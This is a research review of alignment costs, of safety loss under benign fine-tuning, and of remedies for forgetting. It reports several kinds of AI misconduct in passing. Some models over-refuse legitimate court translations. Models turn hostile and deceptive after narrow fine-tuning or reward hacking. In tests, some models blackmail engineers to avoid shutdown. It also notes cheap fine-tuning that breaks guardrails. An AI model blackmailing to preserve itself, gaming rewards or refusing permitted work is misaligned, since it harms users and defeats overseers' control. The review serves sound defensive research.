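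Some of this damage is easy to undo. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) describes an RLHF model that looked very badly calibrated until the researchers raised its temperature to 2.5, which largely fixed the problem on several tests. Temperature divides the logarithm of the odds, so a temperature of 2.5 changes the probabilities of two options from 99% and 1% to 86% and 14% without changing their order. The model's probabilities therefore still carried much of the information about which answers were more doubtful, but the model had become too confident in all of them.

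Preference training may not be the main cause of poor calibration. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that instruction tuning worsened calibration and that RLHF had little further effect. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) found the same problem in newer models, the DPO versions of Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, and reduced it with either a temperature change or further fine-tuning. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes the problem to the tests that developers train towards. Most of these tests score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a model scores higher by guessing confidently.

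### Answers that are too alike

Preference training also gives a model a reason to repeat itself. With a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal model gives each answer y a probability proportional to

P_old(y) · exp(reward(y)/β).

Suppose the old model is equally likely to write two stories, and a reward model scores one 1.0 and the other 0.9. With the penalty weight β at 0.1, the new model writes the higher-scoring story 73% of the time. With β at 0.02, it does so more than 99% of the time, although readers might barely notice the difference in quality. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that without the penalty, the best strategy is to always give the highest-scoring answer. The preference data can add to the effect. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites evidence that annotators favour familiar text, and that the recurring names and settings in AI stories come from preference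 data.

Much of the narrowing in a model's outputs happens before preference training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models through every stage. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The reasoning version lost 62% of the base model's diversity during SFT, when it imitated two teacher models, and hardly any more after that. The chat version, which learned from more varied sources, lost 38% during SFT and another 23% during DPO. Both kept little more than a third of the base model's diversity, while models trained by RL directly from the base model kept 93% on average.

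Some of this loss of diversity is an improvement, since a model that stops making mistakes gives less varied answers. Karouzos and colleagues therefore also measured diversity among correct answers alone. On a test of following instructions, 83% of the drop remained, but on a set of Python problems only 38% did. For stories, where variety is valuable in itself, diversity fell by 63%, yet an AI judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The training therefore helps people who want one good story but not those who want many different ideas.

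The sameness of a model's answers also breaks a common way of detecting uncertainty, which is to sample several answers and check whether they agree. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) found that all sampled answers had the same meaning on 4.0% of questions for a model trained with Zephyr's recipe, but on only 0.5% for one trained with Tulu 3's. The probabilities of individual tokens still helped identify uncertainty. A model's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 84.4% to 93.2% when it answered only the half for which those probabilities showed the least uncertainty.

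### Refusing harmless requests

Safety training can make a model refuse requests that only look dangerous. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), which tested older open models, found that Llama 2 7B wrongly refused 51% of the test prompts after ordinary refusal training, but 17% with circuit breakers, a method that disrupts the internal activity behind harmful answers. Over-refusal therefore depends heavily on the training method, though the comparison is fair only if both versions are equally safe.

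Some newer models still refuse legitimate requests in some kinds of work. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) asked five open models to translate and summarise criminal-law texts, which often describe violence. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 20B refused a significant number of requests. Llama, Apertus 70B and Gemma 4 31B often added disclaimers, especially to translations, where a court would not want them. Qwen3 32B did neither, so a model can handle such texts without refusing. This result does not show how Qwen3 32B treats dangerous requests.

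The refusing models can presumably still translate, but that doesn't help a court clerk whose request they refuse. Developers can train models not to refuse safe requests. For GPT-4, OpenAI rewarded the model for refusing forbidden requests and for answering a set of prompts known to be safe.

### Conflict, poor data or changed habits?

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) treats the tax as a true conflict between goals, defining it as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause. Some goals do conflict. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 at first mixed languages in its reasoning, so the company added a reward for using a single language. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes DeepSeek as reporting "a slight degradation in the model's performance" in exchange for more readable text. Rewarding pleasing answers likewise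 tends to make answers less varied, and any rule about borderline requests will sometimes lead the model to refuse a harmless one.

But an unavoidable trade-off between alignment and capability cannot explain most of the large losses, because some methods improved both. On-policy distillation improved safety and reasoning, and averaging the early layers raised both the reward and the old abilities. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must fall when the other rises.

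Narrow training data explains more of the capability loss. The worst losses in reasoning came from full fine-tuning on a thousand near-identical refusals, and InstructGPT recovered most of its lost abilities when OpenAI broadened the training text. Whether the data is on-policy also matters, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because InstructGPT was trained on its own newly generated answers, with a KL penalty, and still lost 18 points on reading comprehension.

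Training on broad data can also make a model worse at some tasks. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's developers say that scores on AIME'24, a mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell after the last two stages of training, which covered general skills. They suspect that the wider range of tasks weakened the model's specialised ability on hard problems. Those stages taught much besides human preferences, so the drop is an example of general interference and only partly an alignment tax.

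The third explanation is that training changes how the model answers by default, and this change lowers its benchmark score even though it can still do the task. In InstructGPT's results, for example, SFT alone lowered the largest model's DROP score from 27.5 to 15.8 when the prompt contained only the question. When the prompt also contained solved examples, the SFT model scored 35.9, slightly above GPT-3's 35.3. DROP scores an answer by its overlap with a short reference, so a correct answer in a full sentence loses marks.

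After RLHF, however, solved examples did not raise the score, which stayed at 27.8. Changed habits also don't explain all the damage in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), which trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a form of DPO. The model's score changed by no more than five points on extracting information and fell a little on producing structured data, but it fell severely on a routing task. Some of the routing failures were answers in the wrong format, and these were temporary. Wrong answers in the right format kept increasing as training pushed the preferred and rejected answers further apart. Careful scoring kept the researchers from reporting a general collapse, but it still showed a loss on routing.

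Changing the temperature corrects much of the overconfidence in some models, but Karouzos and colleagues could not restore the diversity of Olmo 3's answers by making the reasoning model answer directly. The evidence therefore fits a mixture of causes. Avoidable damage from narrow training accounts for most of the large losses, and changes in how models respond make many measured losses look bigger than they are. A smaller part comes from a conflict between training goals.

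### Why a small tax matters

Ouyang and colleagues worried about the tax because it gives people a reason to use unaligned models. "Any technique with a high tax might not see adoption," they wrote. Training the largest InstructGPT model with RLHF added little computation, less than 2% of what GPT-3 had needed. A loss of ability is harder to accept when a competitor's model is almost as good, because customers can see the loss in the benchmark scores.

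A developer's incentive to accept a loss of capability depends on who benefits from the alignment. People preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to accept some losses on academic tests. Alibaba made a similar choice with Qwen3, giving up some performance on hard problems for a more versatile model. Most customers don't reward a developer in this way for a model that refuses to help with a weapon. A developer choosing between Huang and colleagues' two versions of s1.1-32B could keep far more of the model's reasoning ability with the one that still answered 31% of harmful prompts.

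Safety methods are more likely to be adopted if they fit into existing training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) counts both lost ability and difficulty of implementation as part of a method's alignment tax. The paper's method adds synthetic text about AI to the pretraining data. It needs no new algorithm and had only a marginal effect on general capabilities.

It is unclear whether alignment training still makes the largest models less capable. DeepSeek and Alibaba both reported losses from making their reasoning models more readable or more versatile, though DeepSeek called its loss slight. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also describes a final RL stage meant to improve helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning together, so developers do not assume that these goals must conflict. No before-and-after comparison seems to be public for the largest closed models of 2025 and 2026. The best-known comparison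 is still GPT-4's from 2023, which found no loss but used only multiple-choice questions. Such questions can miss losses on other kinds of task. After RLHF, InstructGPT lost about three points on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test, but 18 on reading comprehension.

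## Why can harmless fine-tuning weaken a model's safety behaviour, and what protects it?

A chat model fine-tuned on ordinary questions and answers may start helping with harmful requests it used to refuse. In *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. Both models gave more harmful responses on average than before, according to a summary by Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025). In a policy brief for Stanford HAI, a research institute, Qi's team says that fine-tuning on ten deliberately harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, broke GPT-3.5 Turbo's guardrails.

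### Harmful answers before and after

Researchers usually measure safety by the attack success rate, the share of a fixed set of harmful prompts that get an unsafe answer. They use this name even when nobody intends an attack. Another language model usually judges whether each answer is unsafe.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, tested newer open models before and after training on Alpaca. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained similar models on tasks with checkable answers, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer. The two studies used different prompts and judges.

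| Model | Training data | Weights trained | Before | After | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 Alpaca examples | All | 6.2 | 75.4 | GPT-4o mini |
| | 100 Alpaca examples | LoRA | 6.2 | 2.4 | GPT-4o mini |
| | 5,000 Alpaca examples | LoRA | 6.2 | 44.8 | GPT-4o mini |
| | GSM8K | LoRA | 5.1 | 6.9 | Llama Guard 3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 Alpaca examples | All | 7.3 | 63.6 | GPT-4o mini |
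| | 5,000 Alpaca examples | LoRA | 7.3 | 9.1 | GPT-4o mini |
| Qwen3 8B | GSM8K | LoRA | 6.8 | 7.0 | Llama Guard 3 |
| Qwen3 4B | GSM8K | LoRA | 27.0 | 8.5 | Llama Guard 3 |

The most alarming figure, Llama's rise to 75.4%, comes from training that also damaged the model's other abilities so badly that few businesses would deploy it. Its MMLU score fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after those 100 examples, which, corrected for guessing, is a net loss of about 31% of the answers it had known. After 5,000 examples it scored 28.0%, barely better than guessing.

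The results for Qwen2.5 7B are better evidence that refusals are unusually fragile, because its MMLU score fell by less than five points while its rate of harmful answers rose by 56 points.

Larger models also refuse less often after harmless fine-tuning. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) trained three models on Dolly with LoRA and scored their answers with StrongREJECT, an automatic measure of harmfulness. The scores rose substantially in all three, to 0.30 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.20 for Qwen2.5 14B and 0.22 for Qwen2.5 32B.

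Fine-tuning can also make a model more cautious, as Qwen3 4B's result suggests. In CapTrack, supervised training made Gemma refuse more. Fraser and colleagues tuned GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service in 2025, and on average the tuned models complied with fewer harmful requests than the original. OpenAI tests customers' models before releasing them and may add other safeguards, so we can't tell from this result what the training alone would have done. When the tuned models did comply, some of their answers were more toxic than any the original gave.

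### Why the scores are hard to compare

Fraser and colleagues repeatedly trained small open models with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed, which controls chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. After four passes through Dolly, one copy of Llama 3.2 1B complied with 73% of the 440 harmful prompts and another with 82%. A nine-point difference between two protective methods could therefore come from the seed alone. Every tuned version of the open models was still clearly less safe than its original.

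Whether fine-tuning appears to make a model safer or less safe can depend on the test prompts and on the judge that scores the answers. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, it became safer on the SORRY-Bench benchmark but less safe on BeaverTails-Intent. As they trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama on Alpaca, Llama Guard flagged fewer of its answers as harmful, but a second judge rated it as complying with more requests. Both results can be right, because a model can comply with a dubious request without saying anything dangerous.

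Sometimes the model judging the answers mislabels harmless ones as unsafe. After Qwen3 4B was trained on multiple-choice science questions, it often answered the safety test with a single letter too, and Llama Guard, the judge, labelled many of these letters unsafe. The measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend checking whether the answers are coherent before interpreting a safety score.

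Studies also disagree on the effect of longer training. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' runs, safety usually fell during the first two passes through the data and then improved. In Fraser and colleagues' runs with open models, it got worse or stayed equally bad. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety rose two points after LoRA training on GSM8K, but *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety loss with the same method, dataset and Llama model.

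Small changes in the rate of harmful responses are therefore hard to interpret without repeated runs. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), an AI auditor compared a model before and after training on Alpaca. The rate rose from 5.33% to 7.33%, and the auditor concluded that the safety behaviour was intact. That may be right, but a difference of two percentage points is too small to confirm it.

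### Refusals that depend on the first few words

A language model generates each word based on the words before it, so an answer that begins "I'm sorry" usually continues as a refusal, and one that begins with the first step of a recipe usually continues with the second. Safety training can therefore achieve much of its aim by changing only the opening words of an answer. Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data can then undo that change, because nearly every answer in the data starts by helping.

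Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 95% of the time when its answer opens with an apology and 5% of the time when it opens any other way. If 99% of its answers to harmful requests open with an apology, it refuses about 94% of those requests. If fine-tuning cuts the share of apologetic openings to 30%, it refuses 32%, even though it is as likely as before to refuse after either kind of opening.

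Guo and colleagues tested this by starting the tuned models' answers with a fixed apology. They used two versions of Llama 3.1 8B that had received extra safety training before being fine-tuned on the 100 Alpaca examples. In the version trained on about 10,000 refusals, the apology cut harmful answers from 59.6% to 2.1%. In the version trained on 256 safety examples, it cut them from 85.7% to 34.9%, so this model often still complied after apologising. More safety training may have made refusals depend less on how they open.

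A model with no safety training might also follow "I'm sorry" with a refusal, since people usually do, so the refusal is not conclusive evidence that the original safety training survived. Running the same test on a base model would show how much of the effect comes from ordinary language.

Other evidence suggests that the tuned model still recognises harmful requests. *DataShield* (2026) compared models' internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts and found that the two remained clearly separable after benign fine-tuning, but the tendency to comply had increased. Guo and colleagues also found that signals favouring refusal still grew through the later layers of the tuned Llama, but signals favouring compliance grew more.

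### A pull back towards pretraining

A second explanation is that pretraining uses vastly more text than safety training, so a model's refusals may be much less firmly established than the habits it learned in pretraining. On this view, further training on almost anything lets the model move back towards those habits. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the leading explanations and calls it "elasticity".

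Fraser and colleagues kept the questions in the Alpaca and Dolly datasets but replaced the answers with ones that Llama 3.2 1B had written itself, then trained the model on them. It became far less harmful than when it was trained on the original answers, and after the first pass on one dataset it was even safer than before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning alone therefore doesn't bring back the model's old habits. This fits the earlier finding that models forget less when they learn from their own outputs.

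However, fine-tuning a model on its own answers teaches it little, so it may change the weights too little to trigger a return to pretrained behaviour. The runs in which safety recovered as training went on are stronger evidence against a simple return. The size of the pretraining data may help explain why a few examples can undo so much safety training, but it doesn't predict which examples will do so, or when the loss of safety will reverse.

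### Overlap between the new task and safety

The third explanation is gradient interference, in which training on the new examples works against the model's tendency to refuse. A harmless example can have this effect if its answer resembles a compliant answer to a dangerous request. Fraser and colleagues cite research in which examples containing lists, bullet points or mathematical formats weakened safety the most.

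Conflicting examples are not the whole cause, because most of the loss remained when Guo and colleagues left out the worst ones. They used two published ranking methods to pick the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict, then trained Llama 3.1 8B on them. The model gave harmful answers to 52.7% of harmful prompts with the first method and 66.7% with the second, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. Choosing examples with less conflict can therefore reduce the loss, but for the model with 10,000 extra refusals, the second method raised the rate from 63.4% to 70.6%.

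The test is limited because a gradient describes only the next small step of training, and an example that doesn't conflict with safety at the start may do so later. This limits how well any ranking made before training can work, and so limits filtering too.

### Drift out of a safe region

The last explanation is that a model may stay safe when fine-tuning shifts its weights slightly in any direction, but abruptly lose its safety behaviour once the weights leave a region around their original values. Researchers call this region a safety basin.

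Wang, Zhang and colleagues followed the path in Qwen3 8B. They first trained one copy of the model on harmful answers and took the difference between its weights and the original's as a "danger direction", V. Then they fine-tuned the original on 5,000 examples from Dolly and measured how far it had moved along V:

drift = (current weights − original weights) · V/|V|.

As the drift rose steadily from 0 to 6, a safety score from a reward model fell only from about 5 to 4. The drift then slowed, but the score fell below 1. One would expect this pattern if a safe region has an edge.

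The danger direction may not be specific to danger, though. The researchers produced it with SFT, the same method they used on Dolly, but used DPO for a comparable "safety direction". Learning to imitate written answers may change models in similar ways whatever the answers contain. A fairer control would use SFT on the same harmful questions with safe answers.

In related work, Guo and colleagues report that after benign fine-tuning, the final layer's curvature became 11.2 times sharper for refusals but only 1.2 times sharper for science questions. They conclude that fine-tuning disrupts a narrow route from recognising harm to refusing it.

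The sharpness measure may only reflect the loss of refusals. It uses squared gradients of the log-probability of a refusal. For a single token with probability p, the gradient with respect to the token's own score is 1 − p. If p falls from 0.99 to 0.5, the squared gradient rises from 0.0001 to 0.25, a 2,500-fold increase. A model that has become less likely to refuse will therefore tend to look sharper, whatever the cause.

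Another of their tests has a similar problem. Copying the final layer's activity from the safe model into the tuned one, at the point where the answer begins, restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. But the final layer's output determines the choice of word almost directly, so copying it would restore the preference even if all the damage were in earlier layers.

These explanations can all be partly true because they cover different things: where the change appears, why the old behaviour was weak, which data does harm and how the weights change. The best-supported point is that the fine-tuned model still largely recognises harmful requests but is less likely to refuse them. In the terms used for other skills, the refusal has mostly become harder to reach. It is much less clear what happens inside the weights.

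### Learning to answer what it used to refuse

The effect of fine-tuning data on safety may depend on how the data changes the model's behaviour, not just on its content. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to respond helpfully to harmless requests it had tended to refuse. The model then became more willing to answer harmful requests as well.

An AI judge rated the answers to a set of harmful prompts from 1, a clear refusal, to 5, explicit help. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 1.01 before training. It averaged 1.13 after training on ordinary Alpaca data, 2.82 after training on the harmless but previously refused requests, and 4.64 after training on openly harmful data. The order was the same in a smaller Llama and in Qwen3 4B. The model's refusal rate on ordinary requests changed little, from 3.0% before training to 3.5% after.

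The model's refusals of harmful requests stayed mostly in place when it could fit the new answers by learning a narrow exception. They weakened when the training required a large change that no simple exception could cover, apparently because the model learned to refuse less in general.

This also helps explain why the ordinary Alpaca run had so little effect. A model that already answers everyday questions can learn from them without giving up any refusals. Guo and colleagues' 100-example LoRA run is consistent with that result. But their full fine-tuning on ordinary data did weaken refusals, so reversing refusals is one cause of the loss of safety behaviour but can't be the only one.

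The finding matters to developers because they often want a model to stop refusing harmless requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes this over-refusal as a side effect of safety data, which teaches models to react to harmless cues as well as harmful ones. It is reasonable to remove those reactions, but training only on harmless requests may also make the model refuse fewer harmful ones. OpenAI's rewards for GPT-4 covered both forbidden and safe requests.

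### When narrow training changes general conduct

In all these cases a user has to ask for something harmful. In 2025, Betley and colleagues described a stranger effect, which they named emergent misalignment. After they fine-tuned models to write insecure code, the models expressed hostility to humans, gave malicious advice and behaved deceptively in conversations unrelated to code. The training data was not harmless, but it was narrow, and a company could conceivably have similar code in an archive of old, faulty software.

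Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, looked for the same effect in Gemma 3 4B, which accepts images. They trained it on about 1,500 photographs of faces paired with racist questions and answers, then tested it on general questions. An AI judge scored the misalignment of its answers from 0 to 100, and they used the worst of three answers to each question. The average score on questions about everyday photographs rose from 1.4 to 70.7. On questions without images, it reached 41.2.

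The text result is the clearer evidence of a general change. Many everyday photographs presumably show people, so some of the higher score with images may come from the trained racism carrying over to similar pictures. But a developer who tested only with text could miss the change. When Gulati and Raval trained a much smaller LoRA addition, the score was 39.1 with images and only 1.2 without.

The paper also reports that mixing 10% harmful data with 90% benign data raised the image score to 39.12, with an uncertainty of 1.51. It gives the same two numbers for the smaller LoRA addition trained entirely on harmful data. One may be a copying error, so the result for the 10% mix needs checking before anyone relies on it.

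Gulati and Raval cite several studies that found shared directions in models' internal activity, which recur in harmful answers on unrelated subjects. This may explain why a model generalises so widely from bad code or racist captions. If one adjustment makes all kinds of harmful answers more likely, it may be the easiest way to fit a narrow set of them. Palit and colleagues found something similar with facts, where the quickest way to learn new answers was to shift many old ones together.

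The effect extends beyond imitation. Gulati and Raval also cite work on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Models that learned to do this on seemingly harmless tasks became misaligned in other ways. A faulty test in an RL environment could therefore affect more than the model's coding.

### Protection before and during training

Giving a model more safety training before release does not reliably protect it. After Guo and colleagues trained their models on about 10,000 extra refusals, the models gave no harmful answers. Fine-tuning all the weights on 100 Alpaca examples then raised the rate of harmful answers to 59.6% for Llama and 67.5% for Qwen.

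Restricting the update helps much more, at least in short training. With LoRA, the ordinary Llama's rate was 2.4% after 100 examples but 44.8% after 5,000. Qwen's rate was only 9.1% after 5,000, so the protection depends on the model as well as the amount of data. Guo and colleagues also tried a method that favours flat regions of the loss. It cut Qwen's rate after 100 examples from 63.6% to 32.7%, but gave no protection after 5,000.

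SafeLoRA restricts the direction of the update. It takes the difference between a model's weights before and after alignment,

V = W_aligned − W_base,

and uses it to define a safe set of directions. If part of a LoRA update departs too far from that set, SafeLoRA replaces it with its projection, the component that lies within the set. It needs no safety data and no extra training, but it does need the base model's weights.

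In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1 8B, SafeLoRA's results depended heavily on its settings. Ordinary LoRA training on GSM8K gave 68.5% accuracy and 6.9% harmful answers. One SafeLoRA version more than halved harmful answers, to 3.2%, while accuracy fell only to 67.8%. The safest version reduced harmful answers to 2.5%, but its accuracy was only 49.7%. On a set of science questions, the most accurate SafeLoRA version was four points less accurate than ordinary LoRA and gave 6.7% harmful answers instead of 3.6%.

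SafeLoRA corrects the weights after training, while other methods change the training itself. AsFT, which Vishnubhotla and colleagues describe but did not test, constrains every gradient step to follow the safe directions. *RefusalGuard* aims to preserve the internal structure that produces refusals, and reports much better safety than ordinary LoRA after training on GSM8K, with competitive accuracy.

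Another approach removes the model's ability to produce harmful answers, so that safety depends less on refusal. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* pruned weights to do this before training on Dolly. After training, harmfulness was 88% lower in the pruned 8-billion-parameter Llama than in the unpruned version, 59% lower in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen and 32% lower in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen. The benefit shrank as model size increased, which is a reason for caution about larger models, although three models from two families can't establish a trend.

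A developer could also protect the opening words of each answer, for example by penalising changes to the first few tokens more heavily than changes to the rest. The experiments with a fixed apology suggest that this would preserve many refusals. Using the fixed apology in a product would not work, because the model would apologise for harmless requests too. However, *Safety Offset Learning* cites an attack that bypasses defences limited to the first tokens.

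### Screening the data

Filtering out harmful training data only partly protects a model's safety behaviour. Microsoft checks customers' training data for content such as hate, violence and self-harm, and rejects files that fail. But in *Safety Offset Learning*, a standard safety classifier flagged none of the harmless examples that weakened refusals.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues therefore score each example by its effect on the weights. They calculate the update that one example would cause and compare its direction with the danger and safety directions:

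risk = Σ [cos(update, danger) − cos(update, safety)],

summed over the weight matrices. A high score means that the example pushes the model more towards the harmful copy than the safe one. The scores predicted which groups of examples would do more damage, including in other models. They inherit the doubt about what the danger direction measures, and like Guo and colleagues' rankings they describe a single step from the start. Filtering can lower the risk, but a developer still needs to test the finished model.

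### Testing and repair afterwards

Providers who run fine-tuning for customers can do that testing themselves. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide says the company checks every fine-tuned model in 13 categories, including illicit advice, self-harm and threats. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks deployment and tells the customer which category failed. Microsoft tests fine-tuned models in simulated conversations before customers can deploy them.

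Such a gate can catch a safety loss whatever caused it, provided the test prompts reveal it. But its results are only as consistent as its measurements. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer with a harmless data-analysis task reports that a retrained GPT-4.1 mini failed, although the same data, seed and settings had passed before. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent the problem. Nobody runs such a gate for a company that fine-tunes an open model on its own machines.

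If fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals, a small amount of safety training can often restore them. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, Guo and colleagues needed only ten safety examples to bring the rate of harmful answers back to 0%, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000 Alpaca examples. The safety training mostly preserved other abilities, but one Llama model lost 10.6 points on a reading test. A model can also score 0% by refusing too much, so the developer should also check that it answers harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

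Since so few examples can restore refusals, mixing some into the fine-tuning data from the start is an obvious precaution. Adding more harmless examples is not a substitute. In *Safety Offset Learning*, adding up to 2,000 harmless examples to 1,000 that reversed refusals lowered a small Llama model's harmfulness score from 2.47 to between 1.53 and 2.43, depending on the mixture.

Emergent misalignment seems harder to repair than lost refusals. Gulati and Raval retrained their misaligned models on benign answers and separately tried steering, which subtracts the misaligned direction from the model's internal activity as it generates text. Both methods reduced the misalignment substantially, retraining more than steering, but neither eliminated it.

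### Teaching reasons

Most of these protections try to preserve the model's refusals. Another approach aims to teach safety in a way that carries over to new situations, so that it depends less on particular prompts or opening words.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, followed earlier tests that put AI models in fictional ethical dilemmas. In those tests, some models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Training on similar dilemmas with good behaviour as the answer suppressed the blackmail in the test but did not reduce misalignment in separate audits, according to a summary in the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier*. The training also made the test less useful as a warning of misalignment.

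Training examples worked better when they included the reasoning behind the good behaviour. According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, training on good responses alone reduced blackmail from 22% to 15%, while adding ethical deliberation to those responses reduced it to 3%.

More surprisingly, models also improved when trained on data that didn't resemble the test. Kutasov and colleagues trained models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. In the test, the model itself faces the dilemma, so it had to apply what it had learned as an adviser to its own conduct. Clauday reports that 3 million tokens of this advice were as effective as 85 million tokens that imitated the test. Documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and stories about AIs behaving well, also helped.

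The improvement seems to survive at least some later training. The newsletter Savvymonk reports that the better-aligned checkpoints kept their lead throughout a subsequent RL run. But Anthropic chose that RL itself, and earlier evidence suggests that RL disrupts existing behaviour less than SFT does. The result therefore doesn't show that the improvement would survive a customer's SFT on thousands of narrow examples.

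In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), however, Anthropic's Jack Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that the most direct training failed to generalise. A developer can tell whether training has generalised only by testing the model in situations unlike the ones it trained on, and by repeating those tests after every later round of training.

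## Do replay, penalties, small adapters and weight averaging prevent forgetting?

Gentler fine-tuning, such as with a lower learning rate, reduces forgetting, but the model usually also learns less of the new task. A remedy is worth using only if it offers a better trade-off between the two.

### A better method or a weaker dose

A curve of stability against plasticity can compare a remedy with ordinary fine-tuning. A tester fine-tunes many copies of the same checkpoint, varying the strength of the remedy, and plots each model's gain on the new task against the old ability it keeps. Ordinary fine-tuning at different learning rates gives a second curve. The remedy is better only if its models keep more old ability for the same gain on the new task.

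Suppose ordinary fine-tuning gains 20 points on the new task and loses 10 on other tasks, while a remedy gains 12 and loses 3. If ordinary fine-tuning at a lower learning rate also gains 12 and loses 3, the remedy does no better than training less. If it loses 6 for the same gain, the remedy has prevented 3 points of loss.

Forgetting scores alone can be misleading. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, a small older language model, on a series of tasks. Forgetting averaged 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA, but full fine-tuning still had the higher average accuracy at the end, 64.5% compared with 59.5%. Final accuracy already reflects forgetting, so LoRA must have learned the tasks much less well in the first place.

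### Replay

Replay mixes material from earlier training into the new training. The loss becomes

L = L_new + λ · L_old,

where a larger λ gives more protection. One old example for every new one of the same length roughly doubles the computation.

Few developers publish their pretraining data, but a language model can generate a substitute. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, prompted Llama 3.2 1B Instruct with only the marker that opens a document, and it generated text resembling pretraining data, such as the title of a medical trial or the first lines of a Python program. They then fine-tuned the model to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, with a KL penalty that kept its predictions on the generated text close to those of the original model. This almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge.

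Public text from Olmo 3's training data worked equally well with the KL penalty. But training the model to predict that text directly caused more forgetting than using no replay. Direct training on text from an unfamiliar source teaches the model new predictions, while the penalty only trains it to keep its old ones.

This may help explain why Thede and colleagues got mixed results when they added general data to their legal training. In models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, the general data reduced forgetting of some abilities but increased it for others, especially default behaviour and instruction handling. Training on broad data from other sources does not necessarily rehearse what a particular model used to do.

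Replay can even help with the new task. Kotha and Liang (2026) report in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* that replaying generic web text during fine-tuning made scarce target data up to 1.87 times as effective in a 150-million-parameter model. In 8-billion-parameter models, replay improved success at web navigation by 4.5% and accuracy on questions in Basque by 2%.

The model also needs spare capacity to learn the new material without forgetting. Marek and colleagues pretrained tiny models on English and then taught them Spanish. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without getting worse at English. One pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other, even with replay. Some small released models were trained on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter, so they may be close to this limit.

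The largest example is an insurance model with 235 billion parameters from the Chinese company Ant Group. In *An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) added 110,000 general examples to the training data, with answers written by the base model. The finished model averaged 81.77 on general benchmarks, compared with 81.40 for Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoning model of the same size, though it scored about one point lower on MMLU-Pro. The result shows that a very large model can specialise with little average loss, but not how much replay contributed, because they did not train a version without replay and the model also went through RL.

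### Penalties on the weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), introduced in 2017, needs old data only once, before the new training begins. It builds on the formula that estimates forgetting as half the squared distance moved times the curvature. EWC adds such an estimate to the new task's loss:

L = L_new + (λ/2) · Σ F_i · (w_i − w_i,old)².

F_i is the Fisher information of weight i, the average squared gradient of the log-probability that the old model gives to the correct output. When the model predicts the old data well, F_i approximates the curvature of the old loss along that weight. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) derives the penalty this way, treating the old loss as a quadratic bowl around the old weights.

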